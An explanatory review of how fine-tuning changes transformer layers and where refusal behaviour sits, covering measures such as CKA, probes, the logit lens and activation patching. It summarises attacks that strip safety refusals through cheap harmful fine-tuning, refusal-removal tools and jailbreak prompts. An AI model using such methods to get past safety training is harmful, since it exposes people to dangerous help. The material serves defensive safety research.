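# How fine-tuning changes a transformer layer by layer, and where safety-relevant changes concentrate

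## Transformer layers, fine-tuning, and three meanings of where a change is

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers with the same structure. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized model, has 32 layers. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text. They or their customers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller dataset so that it follows instructions, declines dangerous requests or handles a special task. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that training sets. This in turn changes its activations, the intermediate results it computes anew for each text. Some layers change much more than others.

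Safety researchers care about this unevenness because fine-tuning can undo earlier safety training. If the safety behaviour depends on a few layers, protecting those layers might preserve it. Most of the evidence concerns one behaviour, refusing harmful requests, and almost all of it comes from open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with up to about 14 billion parameters. Little is known about whether the same holds in much larger commercial systems.

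### The residual stream

A transformer begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers called its embedding. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Every layer then adds something to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update for position $i$ at layer $l$ in two steps:

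$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Each layer consists of an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network), and computes new state = old state + attention output + MLP output. The attention part takes as input the states at position $i$ and at all earlier positions. The MLP works on each position separately, so information passes from one token to another only through attention.

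Attention and the MLP both consist mainly of weight matrices. Attention has four: the query and key projections determine how strongly each position attends to earlier ones, the value projection determines what is taken from them, and the output projection maps the result back into the residual stream. In Llama-type models, the MLP has three, called gate, up and down, and the down projection produces what the MLP adds to the residual stream.

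After the last layer, the model normalises (rescales) the final state and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. The model then picks a token, usually the most probable one in this kind of experiment, appends it to the text and runs all the layers again, so a twenty-token refusal takes twenty passes.

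Because each layer only adds to the state it receives, the final state is exactly the sum of the embedding and every attention and MLP output, as *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) sets out. A change made low in the stack therefore enters the input of every layer above it. A later layer can add a vector that cancels one added earlier, so *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) is a little too strong in concluding that the additive structure preserves information and refines it with depth.

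Papers number layers differently. Arditi and colleagues count from 1, whereas *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts from 0, so its "layers 0–17" are the first 18. Models also differ in depth. Google's gemma-2b-it has 18 layers and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B has 48, so layer 15 is near the top of the first and in the lower third of the second. Comparisons across models therefore use the fraction of total depth instead of the layer number.

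Not all transformers still have a single residual stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model family with several parallel residual streams and learned mixing between them. The Flash version has four, and *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) found that a typical attention or MLP block in it effectively uses about two. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume one stream and do not carry over directly. The simple update rule fits the models in the fine-tuning literature, which are mostly Llama, Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Yi.

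### Supervised fine-tuning, preference training and LoRA

In supervised fine-tuning each training example is a prompt with the response that the model ought to give. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective as a search for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the original weights $\theta$:

$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\big(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta\big)$$

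Here $s_i$ is the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever operates the model), $u_i$ the user's message and $a_i$ the target response. The training program computes how a slight change in each weight would affect the sum, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that improves it, and repeats. The formula has no term for layers, so the change can occur in any of them. It has no term for refusal either, so if the dataset contains no harmful requests, the objective doesn't directly penalise answering them.

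Preference training uses comparisons instead of example answers. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a separate reward model to these comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the probabilities the model gave them before DPO. Developers commonly run supervised fine-tuning first, then preference training. Of the 13 chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied, seven had been through preference optimisation, while the other six, the Qwen and Yi models, were aligned by fine-tuning alone. Later training that removes refusal is nearly always supervised, and Lee and colleagues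 list this as a limitation of their results.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper way to run either kind of training. It leaves each original matrix $W$ as it was and learns two thin matrices $A$ and $B$ whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 16 means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or less than 1% as many. Lee and colleagues use rank 16 in their attacks and, by default, attach the adapters only to the four attention projections. This choice partly determines in advance where changes can occur, because the MLP weights stay fixed. The MLPs' activations will still change because their inputs do.

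### Refusal and how researchers score it

In this literature, an aligned model is a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests, among other things. Researchers test for refusal by giving the model a fixed list of harmful requests and labelling each response. Qi and colleagues assembled 330 requests, 30 for each of 11 categories of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibits.

Pattern matching takes the least compute of any way to label refusals. Arditi and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it contains any of a set of stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) counts only phrases at the beginning of the response. Lee and colleagues search the first 400 characters and remove gibberish by discarding text to which the original model assigns too low a probability. Refusal rates from different papers therefore measure slightly different things.

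The other method hands the response to a judge, a second language model that classifies it. Meta's Llama Guard, which returns "safe" or "unsafe", is a common choice. Qi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 grade harmfulness from 1 to 5 and reported the share of responses with a 5. With a safe/unsafe judge the usual summary is the attack success rate, which Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, define over a set $\mathcal{H}$ of harmful requests:

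$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{Judge}(\text{response to } x) = \text{unsafe}\big]$$

This can differ from one minus the refusal rate. Lee and colleagues had both a refusal label and a Llama Guard label for 91,090 responses to harmful requests, and the labels conflicted on 9,653, roughly one in ten. In 8,917 of those cases, the response contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. For example, one fine-tuned Llama model, asked to teach people how to bully others online, answered that it was best to be respectful and kind. That answer contains no phrase on the refusal list, but it doesn't help anyone bully others. The remaining 736 responses contained a refusal phrase, but Llama Guard rated them unsafe.

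Some papers measure attack success only by checking for refusal phrases, so a polite deflection that contains none of them counts as a successful attack. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) does this with a list of 30 phrases, but it also reports a judge model's verdicts and warns that the list can err in both directions. Phrase matching and a judge can differ widely. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026) tested a Qwen model whose weights a tool named Heretic had altered to remove refusal. Attack success was 88% when measured by matching refusal phrases at the start of the response, and 12% when measured by a judge asked for a plain yes or no.

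Judge models also make errors. Davis and colleagues report that swapping one judge for another moved the success rate of a single attack from 6% to 88%. That difference somewhat overstates the effect of the judging, because each judge also helped run the attack and so the responses differed too. Llama-Guard-3-8B did much better in a direct check against people in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), where its labels matched the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 responses. All five errors were safe responses labelled compliant. The sample is small, but a judge with that bias makes attacks look more effective and defences less effective than they are.

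This affects any claim that a particular layer "carries" refusal. An experiment that measures refusal by looking for certain phrases shows where an intervention can remove or restore wording like "I cannot". It doesn't measure whether the model then gives usable help with a harmful request. That needs a separate score, and the same intervention can affect the two scores differently.

### The practical problem

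Companies sell fine-tuning as a routine service, and the customer supplies the data. Qi and colleagues broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20. Harmless data can also weaken refusals. When Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, the attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. After LoRA training on the same number of examples, the rate was 2.4%, but the learning rate and batch size also differed, so LoRA's low rank may not explain the whole difference.

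A provider could prevent this by freezing the whole model, but then customers couldn't fine-tune it. It would therefore be useful to find the layers that matter for safety. If refusal depended on, say, a third of the layers, the provider could freeze those layers, limit how much their weights change, or repair them afterwards, and leave the rest free to learn the customer's task. Each of these approaches requires knowing where safety sits in the model and where fine-tuning damages it, but "where" is ambiguous.

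### Three meanings of "where"

In one sense, a change is in the layers whose weights fine-tuning altered most. Measuring this means subtracting the old weights from the new ones in each layer and calculating the size of the difference, which requires no prompts. However, a small change in the weights may affect refusal much more than a large one.

Another meaning is where the activations change. To measure this, researchers run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and compare their residual streams after each layer. The result depends on the text, so the fine-tuned model can look almost unchanged on cooking questions but very different on requests for malware.

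The third meaning concerns behaviour. One can run the original and fine-tuned models on the same harmful request, replace the fine-tuned model's activation at one layer with the original's, and check whether the fine-tuned model refuses when it continues from there. Repeating this at each layer gives the shallowest one at which restoring the original activation restores the original behaviour.

The update rule explains why the answers can differ. Let $f$ be what a layer adds to the stream before fine-tuning and $f'$ what it adds afterwards, and let $h$ and $h'$ be the states that enter it in the old and the new model. The change in the layer's contribution then splits exactly into two parts:

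$$f'(h') - f(h) = \big[f'(h') - f(h')\big] + \big[f(h') - f(h)\big]$$

The first bracket is the change caused by the layer's own altered weights. The second is the change inherited from the layers below, which comes from applying the layer's original weights to a different input. Freezing a layer makes the first bracket zero but leaves the second unchanged. Comparing weights gives information only about the first, while comparing activations combines both and accumulates them over every layer below. Replacing $h'$ with $h$ removes all inherited change at that point but leaves the altered weights above in place.

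Suppose fine-tuning a 32-layer model changes only layers 5 and 20. The larger change, at layer 20, affects writing style, while the smaller one, at layer 5, removes refusal. The weight change is largest at layer 20. The activations differ from the original model's from layer 5 onward, and the difference may well be largest at the top layer, whose weights did not change. Restoring the original activations just after layer 5 brings refusal back. Now suppose instead that either change alone is enough to remove refusal. The weight changes are the same size as before, but restoring the original activations brings refusal back only when done after layer 20.

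A successful restoration at some layer therefore shows only that, given a clean state at that depth, the altered layers above are not enough to abolish refusal. Lee and colleagues add that those upper layers might still contribute when the state reaching them is already damaged. The result also doesn't show what would happen if a provider froze the layers up to that depth and someone fine-tuned the model again, because the new training run could change the model elsewhere.

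## How change is measured layer by layer

Researchers usually compare the residual streams of an original and a fine-tuned model by computing one number per layer. A plot of those numbers against depth is called the depth profile.

The result depends on the choice of token position as well as the formula. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, averages the state over all the tokens of an input. Lee and colleagues use the last token of the prompt for their probes, and Guo and colleagues use the position where the response begins. If fine-tuning changed the state only at the end of a 200-token prompt, the average would show very little of that change.

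### Raw difference, cosine similarity and angle

In a toy example, a residual stream of two numbers starts at (1, 0), and three layers add (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in that order. To keep the arithmetic simple, each layer's vector does not depend on its input. Fine-tuning changes only layer 1, which now adds (1, 1).

| | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original state | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (3, 2) |
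| Fine-tuned state | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Raw difference | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Cosine similarity | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Angle | 27° | 18° | 11° |

Cosine similarity takes the two states $h$ and $h'$ and gives the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}$$

The differences after layers 2 and 3 are entirely inherited, since those layers have the same weights as before.

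The raw difference is the same at every layer, but cosine similarity rises because the residual stream grows from length 2 to length 3.6, and a fixed difference turns a longer vector by a smaller angle. This makes fine-tuning appear to have affected the top layers least. In a real transformer, the upper layers also respond to their altered input, so the difference can grow, shrink or change direction from layer to layer.

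A change can be harmful even when cosine similarity is high. Suppose the first number in each vector is the final score for a token that begins a refusal, and the second is the score for a token that begins an answer. The original model ends with scores of 3 and 2, so it refuses. The fine-tuned model ends with 3 and 3, so it no longer prefers to refuse, even though cosine similarity is highest at the final layer. The effect of a change depends on which directions the later layers and the unembedding matrix use, which cosine similarity doesn't measure.

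### Procrustes distance and CKA

To compare the models on $n$ inputs, researchers stack each model's states as the rows of a matrix, $X$ for the original model and $Y$ for the fine-tuned one. They then centre each column by subtracting its mean.

Procrustes distance measures how far apart the two sets of points remain after the best possible rotation or reflection of one onto the other. Billa first scales both centred matrices to a total size of 1 and then computes

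$$\Delta_P = \min_{R^\top R = I} \|X - YR\|_F$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The distance is 0 if the sets match up to rotation, and its maximum is $\sqrt{2}$, which means they are essentially uncorrelated. Billa measured it at seven depths, from 10% to 100% of the stack, on 290 inputs, and summarised each profile by the slope of a straight line fitted through the seven points.

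Linear CKA, short for centred kernel alignment, is the more common choice. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, define it for centred matrices as

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

A more intuitive way to compute CKA starts with an $n \times n$ table for each model, containing the dot products between every pair of inputs, so that similar inputs get large entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is treated as one long vector. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and papers on fine-tuning often plot 1 − CKA so that a higher value means more change.

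Rotating one model's activations or multiplying them all by the same number leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching some directions more than others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues chose this sensitivity deliberately. They prove that an index unaffected by every invertible linear transformation gives the same score to any two full-rank sets of activations when there are at least as many coordinates as inputs. This condition is normally met here, since 290 inputs are fewer than the hundreds or thousands of coordinates in a language model's stream.

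Some evidence suggests that CKA and Procrustes distance track useful differences. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested whether pairs of representations that were farther apart also differed more in what a simple classifier could extract from them. On two language tasks, both measures did better than a measure based on canonical correlation. However, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, describes other comparisons in which no single measure was consistently best.

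CKA and Procrustes distance both ignore rotations, a weakness that matters particularly for fine-tuning. Ignoring rotations made sense for Kornblith and colleagues, who wanted to compare networks trained from different random starting points, because those networks have no common coordinate system. But a fine-tuned model shares its coordinate system with the original. If fine-tuning rotated the state at one layer and left the layers above unchanged, those layers would receive the wrong input and behaviour could change a great deal, but CKA would still be 1 and Procrustes distance 0.

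Centring causes a similar problem. If every input in the worked example moves by (0, 1), subtracting the mean removes the whole shift, so both measures show no change at any layer. Real fine-tuning could produce a shift of this kind. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by adding one fixed vector to the stream.

CKA also depends mostly on the directions along which the inputs vary most. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) expresses CKA as a comparison between the principal components of the two sets (their main axes of variation), weighted by how much variance each explains. A refusal signal that accounts for 1% of the variance could disappear with hardly any effect on the score.

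Conversely, CKA can fall when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, found ways to alter a network's CKA values without substantially changing its behaviour. One way is to take two identical sets of activations and move a single input far away in one of them. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, this can bring CKA almost to zero while leaving the classes just as separable. This happens because the distant point dominates that set's table of dot products. If $n$ inputs are spread evenly over $d$ dimensions, CKA approaches roughly $\sqrt{d}/n$ as the point moves away, which is about 0.003 for 1,000 inputs in 10 dimensions.

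Rescaling can have the same effect. If two independent coordinates have equal variance, multiplying one by ten and dividing the next layer's weights for it by ten leaves the network's output unchanged, but CKA drops to 0.71. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that raw linear CKA need not be high even when two networks represent exactly the same function.

Particular CKA values are hard to interpret. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) raises this problem after comparing CKA with stitching, in which researchers join the lower part of one network to the upper part of another and test whether the result works. In those image-classification experiments, the two methods' results could differ considerably. High CKA between successive layers of one model is also weak evidence that a layer does nothing. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) notes that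 it shows similar geometry but doesn't show that the layer copies its input.

Billa used both CKA and Procrustes distance because of Davari and colleagues' warning. The slopes of the two measures had the same sign in all 190 runs with standard training, which makes it less likely that the results reflect a manipulation that affects only one measure. Neither measure can detect uniform shifts or rotations, so their agreement doesn't rule those out.

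### Linear probes

A linear probe tests whether some property can be recovered from a layer, such as whether a request is harmful. Its input is a set of labelled states, and training finds a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

is positive for harmful requests and negative for benign ones.

Researchers can train a new probe on the fine-tuned model to test whether the information is still there in any linear form, or apply the probe trained before fine-tuning, unchanged, to test whether it is still there in the same direction. Lee and colleagues call the unchanged probe a frozen probe.

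There are also two ways to score it. Accuracy is the fraction of prompts on the correct side of zero. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It depends only on how the prompts are ranked. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A linear probe's AUROC and accuracy can diverge sharply after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning adds the same vector $\delta$ to every state, every score changes by $w \cdot \delta$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector. Suppose two harmful prompts scored 2 and 3, two benign ones scored −2 and −1, and all four scores fall by 4. The harmful prompts now score −2 and −1, still above the benign ones at −6 and −5, so AUROC remains 1. But accuracy is only 50%, because every score is now negative and the probe classifies all four prompts as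 benign.

Lee and colleagues observed this when they trained probes at four depths in six original models, then applied them to versions that had undergone harmful fine-tuning, with three training runs per model. Across the 72 combinations of depth, model and run, AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, but accuracy at the old threshold was 0.60 or lower in 49 of them. Accuracy tended to be lower where the scores had moved further (rank correlation −0.80). In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B with new prompts, resetting the threshold using only benign examples raised average accuracy from 0.602 to 0.713, so the old threshold was only part of the problem.

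A high AUROC from a probe isn't strong evidence that safety training survived. Lee and colleagues trained the same probes on three base models without safety training and got an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the aligned versions. Most of the separation evidently comes from pretraining. Some of it comes from vocabulary alone, since a classifier that used only word frequencies reached 0.834 to 0.846 on these prompts. On a more common pairing, AdvBench's harmful requests and Alpaca's ordinary instructions, word frequencies alone reached 0.992, so a high probe score on that pair would mean very little.

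Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects. The later layers may depend on different directions, or on whether the signal exceeds some level. The model could then stop refusing while the probe's ranking of prompts stays the same.

### The logit lens and sparse autoencoders

The logit lens needs no training. It takes the state at an intermediate layer and applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix $W_U$ to it, as though the remaining layers didn't exist. The result is a score for every token at every depth. Guo and colleagues reduce these scores to a margin between a set $\mathcal{R}$ of tokens that typically begin a refusal and a set $\mathcal{C}$ that typically begin a compliant answer:

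$$z_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_\ell), \qquad m_\ell = \max_{t \in \mathcal{R}} z_{\ell,t} - \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_{\ell,t}$$

A positive margin means a refusal token leads. If we skip the normalisation in the worked example and again treat the two numbers as the refusal and compliance scores, the original model's margins are 2, 1 and 1, and the fine-tuned model's are 1, 0 and 0.

The method assumes that intermediate layers encode information in the form that the unembedding matrix decodes. Training doesn't directly push the lower layers to do this, because other layers process their output first. A margin near zero at layer 8 may therefore mean that the model hasn't yet computed whether to refuse, or that the information is present in a form the lens can't decode. The margin also depends on which tokens go on the lists, and an opening such as "Engaging in" can lead to either a warning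 or instructions. Because the method doesn't alter the model's computation, it can't show that a layer causes the refusal.

A sparse autoencoder gives a more detailed comparison. It is a separate small network that rewrites a state as a long list of features, nearly all zero, and then reconstructs the state from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

A sparse autoencoder's training penalises both reconstruction errors and the use of many features at once. Researchers then give a feature a label, such as "legal warnings", based on the texts on which it is most active. To study fine-tuning, they can pass the original and fine-tuned models' states at one layer through the same autoencoder and subtract the average feature values. The differences show which features became more or less active, so they can suggest what changed as well as how much.

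The main difficulty is that an autoencoder trained on the original model has no feature for anything that fine-tuning introduced. Such a change may end up in the reconstruction error $h' - \hat{h}'$, or may activate unrelated features. Comparing the two models' reconstruction errors can reveal some of the changes that end up there. Training one autoencoder on both models reduces the problem but takes more compute. The feature labels are still human guesses, and a feature can change a lot without affecting the response.

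### Measures of a layer's own weights

Researchers can exclude changes inherited from earlier layers by comparing a layer's weights before and after fine-tuning. They compute $\|\Delta W\| / \|W\|$, the size of the weight change relative to the size of the original weights $W$. In one set of experiments, Billa forces this ratio to be equal across layers to test whether larger weight updates explain larger activation changes.

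Unlike this ratio, Fisher sharpness takes some account of behaviour. Guo and colleagues compute it separately for each weight matrix, or block, $b$. They take harmful prompts $x_i$ with refusals $y_i$ as targets, calculate the gradient $g_b^{(i)}$ (how the log-probability of the refusal responds to a small change in each weight of the block), and average the outer products:

$$\hat{F}_b = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_b^{(i)} g_b^{(i)\top}, \qquad A_b = \lambda_{\max}(\hat{F}_b) = \max_{\|v\|=1} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(v \cdot g_b^{(i)}\big)^2$$

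The largest eigenvalue $A_b$ is the sharpness, which measures how strongly refusal probabilities would respond to a small change in the block's weights in the most sensitive direction. Guo and colleagues report the change in sharpness as $\log_{10}$ of the ratio of new sharpness to old, so +1 means ten times as sharp.

Sharpness measures sensitivity, and a sensitive block may not be one that fine-tuning damaged. Part of any rise in sharpness after fine-tuning may also reflect that refusals became less likely. For a single token with probability $p$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$. If a refusal token's probability falls from 99% to 50%, that gradient rises from 0.01 to 0.5 and its square becomes 2,500 times larger, even if the weights affect the logits exactly as before. This factor enters the gradients of every layer, so differences between layers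 are better evidence than the size of the rise in any one layer.

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, separate own and inherited change directly. Their "tuning contribution" compares a chat model with the pretrained model it came from. Here "fine-tuning" therefore means all the training that turned the base model into a chat model, including its safety training. At each layer they take the state $x_l$ that the chat model actually reaches and feed it to both versions of the layer:

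$$\mathrm{PTC}_l = f^{\mathrm{PT}}_l(x_l), \qquad \mathrm{FTC}_l = f^{\mathrm{FT}}_l(x_l) - f^{\mathrm{PT}}_l(x_l)$$

The first term is what the pretrained layer would have added to the stream, and the second is what fine-tuning contributed. Because both versions receive the same input, $\mathrm{FTC}_l$ contains no inherited change. The next state is $x_l + \mathrm{PTC}_l + \mathrm{FTC}_l$, so the split is exact. To get one number per prompt, they add up each term over all layers at the last token and compare the sizes, using the sum of absolute values as the norm:

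$$\mathrm{TuCo} = \frac{\big\|\sum_l \mathrm{FTC}_l\big\|_1}{\big\|\sum_l \mathrm{PTC}_l\big\|_1 + \big\|\sum_l \mathrm{FTC}_l\big\|_1}$$

In the worked example, the fine-tuning terms are (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 0), so they correctly identify layer 1 as the one that changed. The pretraining terms add up to (2, 2), so TuCo is 1 / (4 + 1) = 0.2. Because TuCo sums the terms across layers, it doesn't show which layer changed. It can also miss changes that cancel out. If fine-tuning made layer 1 add an extra (0, 1) and layer 2 subtract it again, TuCo would be zero.

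Nuti and colleagues also prove that if the accumulated fine-tuning terms stay small relative to the pretraining terms throughout the stack, the two models' final states must be close. The bound includes a factor that can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so it is probably far too loose to predict anything about a 32-layer model. They have better evidence from an intervention, in which multiplying every fine-tuning term by a constant between 0.75 and 1.25 changed the model's behaviour. On Llama 2 13B, increasing the terms by 25% raised agreement with statements of Christian belief by 24%.

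Their main safety finding is that TuCo was generally lower on prompts with jailbreak attacks, which are designed to get around a model's refusals, and lower when those attacks succeeded than when they failed. They tested strings of characters optimised to prevent refusal, translation into languages with little training data, and long prompts filled with examples of harmful answers. As a predictor of an attack's success, TuCo had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.94 on four of six models, but only 0.66 on Vicuna 13B and 0.51 on Llama 3 8B, where just 0.24% of attacks succeeded. The language results were also mixed. On Gemma 7B, TuCo was higher for English prompts than for Swahili and Malayalam ones, as expected, but Japanese prompts mostly had lower TuCo than those two.

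Nuti and colleagues interpret this as attacks weakening the effect of fine-tuning inside the model. The results fit that interpretation but show only a correlation. Chat training contains little Swahili, so fine-tuning may contribute less to any Swahili prompt, harmful or not. Their measure of success also relies on phrase matching. They counted an attack as successful if at least two of eight short completions contained no stock refusal phrase.

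### Activation patching in both directions

Activation patching means replacing the state of one model, the recipient, with the state of another, the donor, at a chosen layer.

In the worked example, restoring the original state (2, 0) after layer 1 repairs the output, because the unchanged layers above add (0, 1) and (1, 1) and the stream ends at the original (3, 2). Restoring the original state after layer 2 or layer 3 works too. If fine-tuning had instead changed layer 3 so that it added (1, 2), the states would be (2, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3). Patching after layer 1 or 2 would replace a state with an identical one, and the output would still be wrong. Only a patch after layer 3 would repair it. Patching can therefore distinguish the two damaged models, even though their final states are both (3, 3).

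Patching the original model's activations into the fine-tuned model after the last layer replaces everything the layers have computed, so the fine-tuned model contributes only its final normalisation and unembedding matrix. If fine-tuning didn't change those, the patched model must produce the original output, wherever the damage was. Guo and colleagues patched the last layer of a fine-tuned Llama model, recovered 96.9% of the lost refusal margin, and concluded that the final layer was the dominant cause. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because the same patch would have recovered about as much if layer 1 had caused all the damage. The shallowest layer at which a patch restores the output is the more informative measurement.

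Lee and colleagues call this the transition depth and define it as the shallowest measured layer where patching brings the refusal rate to at least half of its ceiling. The ceiling is the refusal rate when they patch the last layer, and the floor is the fine-tuned model's rate without a patch. They feed both models the same text and overwrite the state at every position in the prompt and for each new token. This creates a hybrid with the original model's layers up to the chosen depth and the fine-tuned model's layers above it.

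Guo and colleagues patch only the position where the response begins, and express the result as a share of the difference between the two models' margins:

$$\mathrm{Effect}(\ell) = \frac{\bar{m}^{(\ell)} - \bar{m}^{\mathrm{recipient}}}{\bar{m}^{\mathrm{donor}} - \bar{m}^{\mathrm{recipient}}}$$

Here $\bar{m}^{(\ell)}$ is the average margin after a patch at layer $\ell$. An effect of 1 means the patch transferred the whole difference. This method leaves the damaged states at earlier positions in place, so attention in the layers above can bring the damage back. A patch at a lower layer leaves more layers where this can happen, so the effect will tend to increase with depth regardless of where the weights changed.

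Any patching experiment needs controls, because overwriting thousands of numbers could change behaviour by itself. Lee and colleagues patch a model with its own state, which should do nothing, and with the original model's state from an unrelated harmless prompt. The second patch left refusal near its lowest level, so the repair depends on the request and isn't a general effect of inserting an undamaged state. The depth measurement is fairly coarse, because the main sweep covers eight layers per model, three apart in a 32-layer model and four or five apart in the deeper ones. In the 32-layer model, a transition depth of 15 means that patching at layer 15 worked and patching at layer 12 didn't.

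Patching can also run in the other direction, with the damaged state going into the original model to see where refusal disappears. If one layer caused all the damage, the two directions give the same depth. They can differ when several layers contribute, as in the earlier example of a 32-layer model with changes at layers 5 and 20:

| What it takes to remove refusal | Shallowest layer where the original state restores it | Shallowest layer where the damaged state removes it |
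|---|---|---|
| The change at layer 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The change at layer 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Either change alone | 20 | 5 |
| Both changes together | 5 | 20 |

An experiment in one direction can't distinguish the first row from the last, or the second from the third. The reverse direction, inserting fine-tuned states into the original model, needs its own control because a state from any fine-tuned model is somewhat foreign to the original. Lee and colleagues took states from a Llama fine-tuned on no harmful examples and inserted them near the top of the original model, whose refusal rate fell to between 0.70 and 0.85.

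## How fine-tuning in general changes activations at each depth

Much of the early evidence that fine-tuning changes later layers most came from BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) tracked BERT's activations in *What Happens to BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* and found larger changes in later layers. Billa notes that nearly all such work used BERT-family models and mostly described the direction of the trend without measuring its size.

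This general pattern is the baseline for any claim about safety. If fine-tuning on Wikipedia changes the top layers most, then finding the largest changes there after harmful fine-tuning isn't evidence that the effects of safety training are located in those layers.

### The usual profile

Billa fine-tuned 15 models with roughly 0.1 to 6.9 billion parameters. Thirteen were transformers. The other two, Mamba and RWKV, carry information forward in a running memory instead of using attention. All the training text came from Wikipedia, but the training objective varied. Some runs continued the model's original training, and others trained it to fill in missing spans of text. Two further methods, SimCSE and Barlow Twins, which Billa calls contrastive objectives, train a model to give matching vectors to two noisy encodings of the same sentence.

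Of the 240 runs, 190 used ordinary training methods, and in 189 of those the slope of the depth profile was positive, meaning that change tended to increase toward the output. The exception, with a slope of −0.03, was a run that trained CodeGen, a 350-million-parameter code model, with Barlow Twins while keeping its normalisation weights frozen. The count slightly overstates the pattern, because Billa froze the bottom half of the layers in a fifth of the 190 runs, which makes a positive slope almost inevitable. Without those runs, the slope was still positive in 151 of 152.

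The slope can be positive even when the top layer isn't the one that changed most. When Billa trained Pythia-160m, a small open research model, with SimCSE, the Procrustes distance was 0.13 at 10% of the depth, about 1.2 from 40% to 75%, and only 0.57 at the final layer. The fitted line still had a slope of 0.42. This profile clearly doesn't fit Billa's description of 189 of the 190 profiles as rising steadily or nearly so.

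Architecture strongly affects how concentrated the change is. According to Billa, the final layer accounts for 42% of the total change in BERT-base and 99% in GPT-2 medium (the paper's table has 41% and 98%). The total is the sum of 1 − CKA over the seven measured depths, so an even spread would put 14% at each. The same calculation with Procrustes distance gives much less extreme figures. The table below shows both calculations for single runs in which the models continued their original kind of training.

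| Model | Final layer's share, using 1 − CKA | Final layer's share, using Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 44% | 27% |
| Pythia-160m | 59% | 28% |
| OPT-125m | 100% | 56% |
| GPT-2 medium | 99% | 62% |

Part of the reason is that, for small changes, 1 − CKA grows roughly with the square of the difference, while Procrustes distance grows in proportion to it. Squaring makes the largest value in a profile stand out more. GPT-2's change is more concentrated than BERT's on both measures, but the 99% figure does not mean that the rest of GPT-2 stayed the same.

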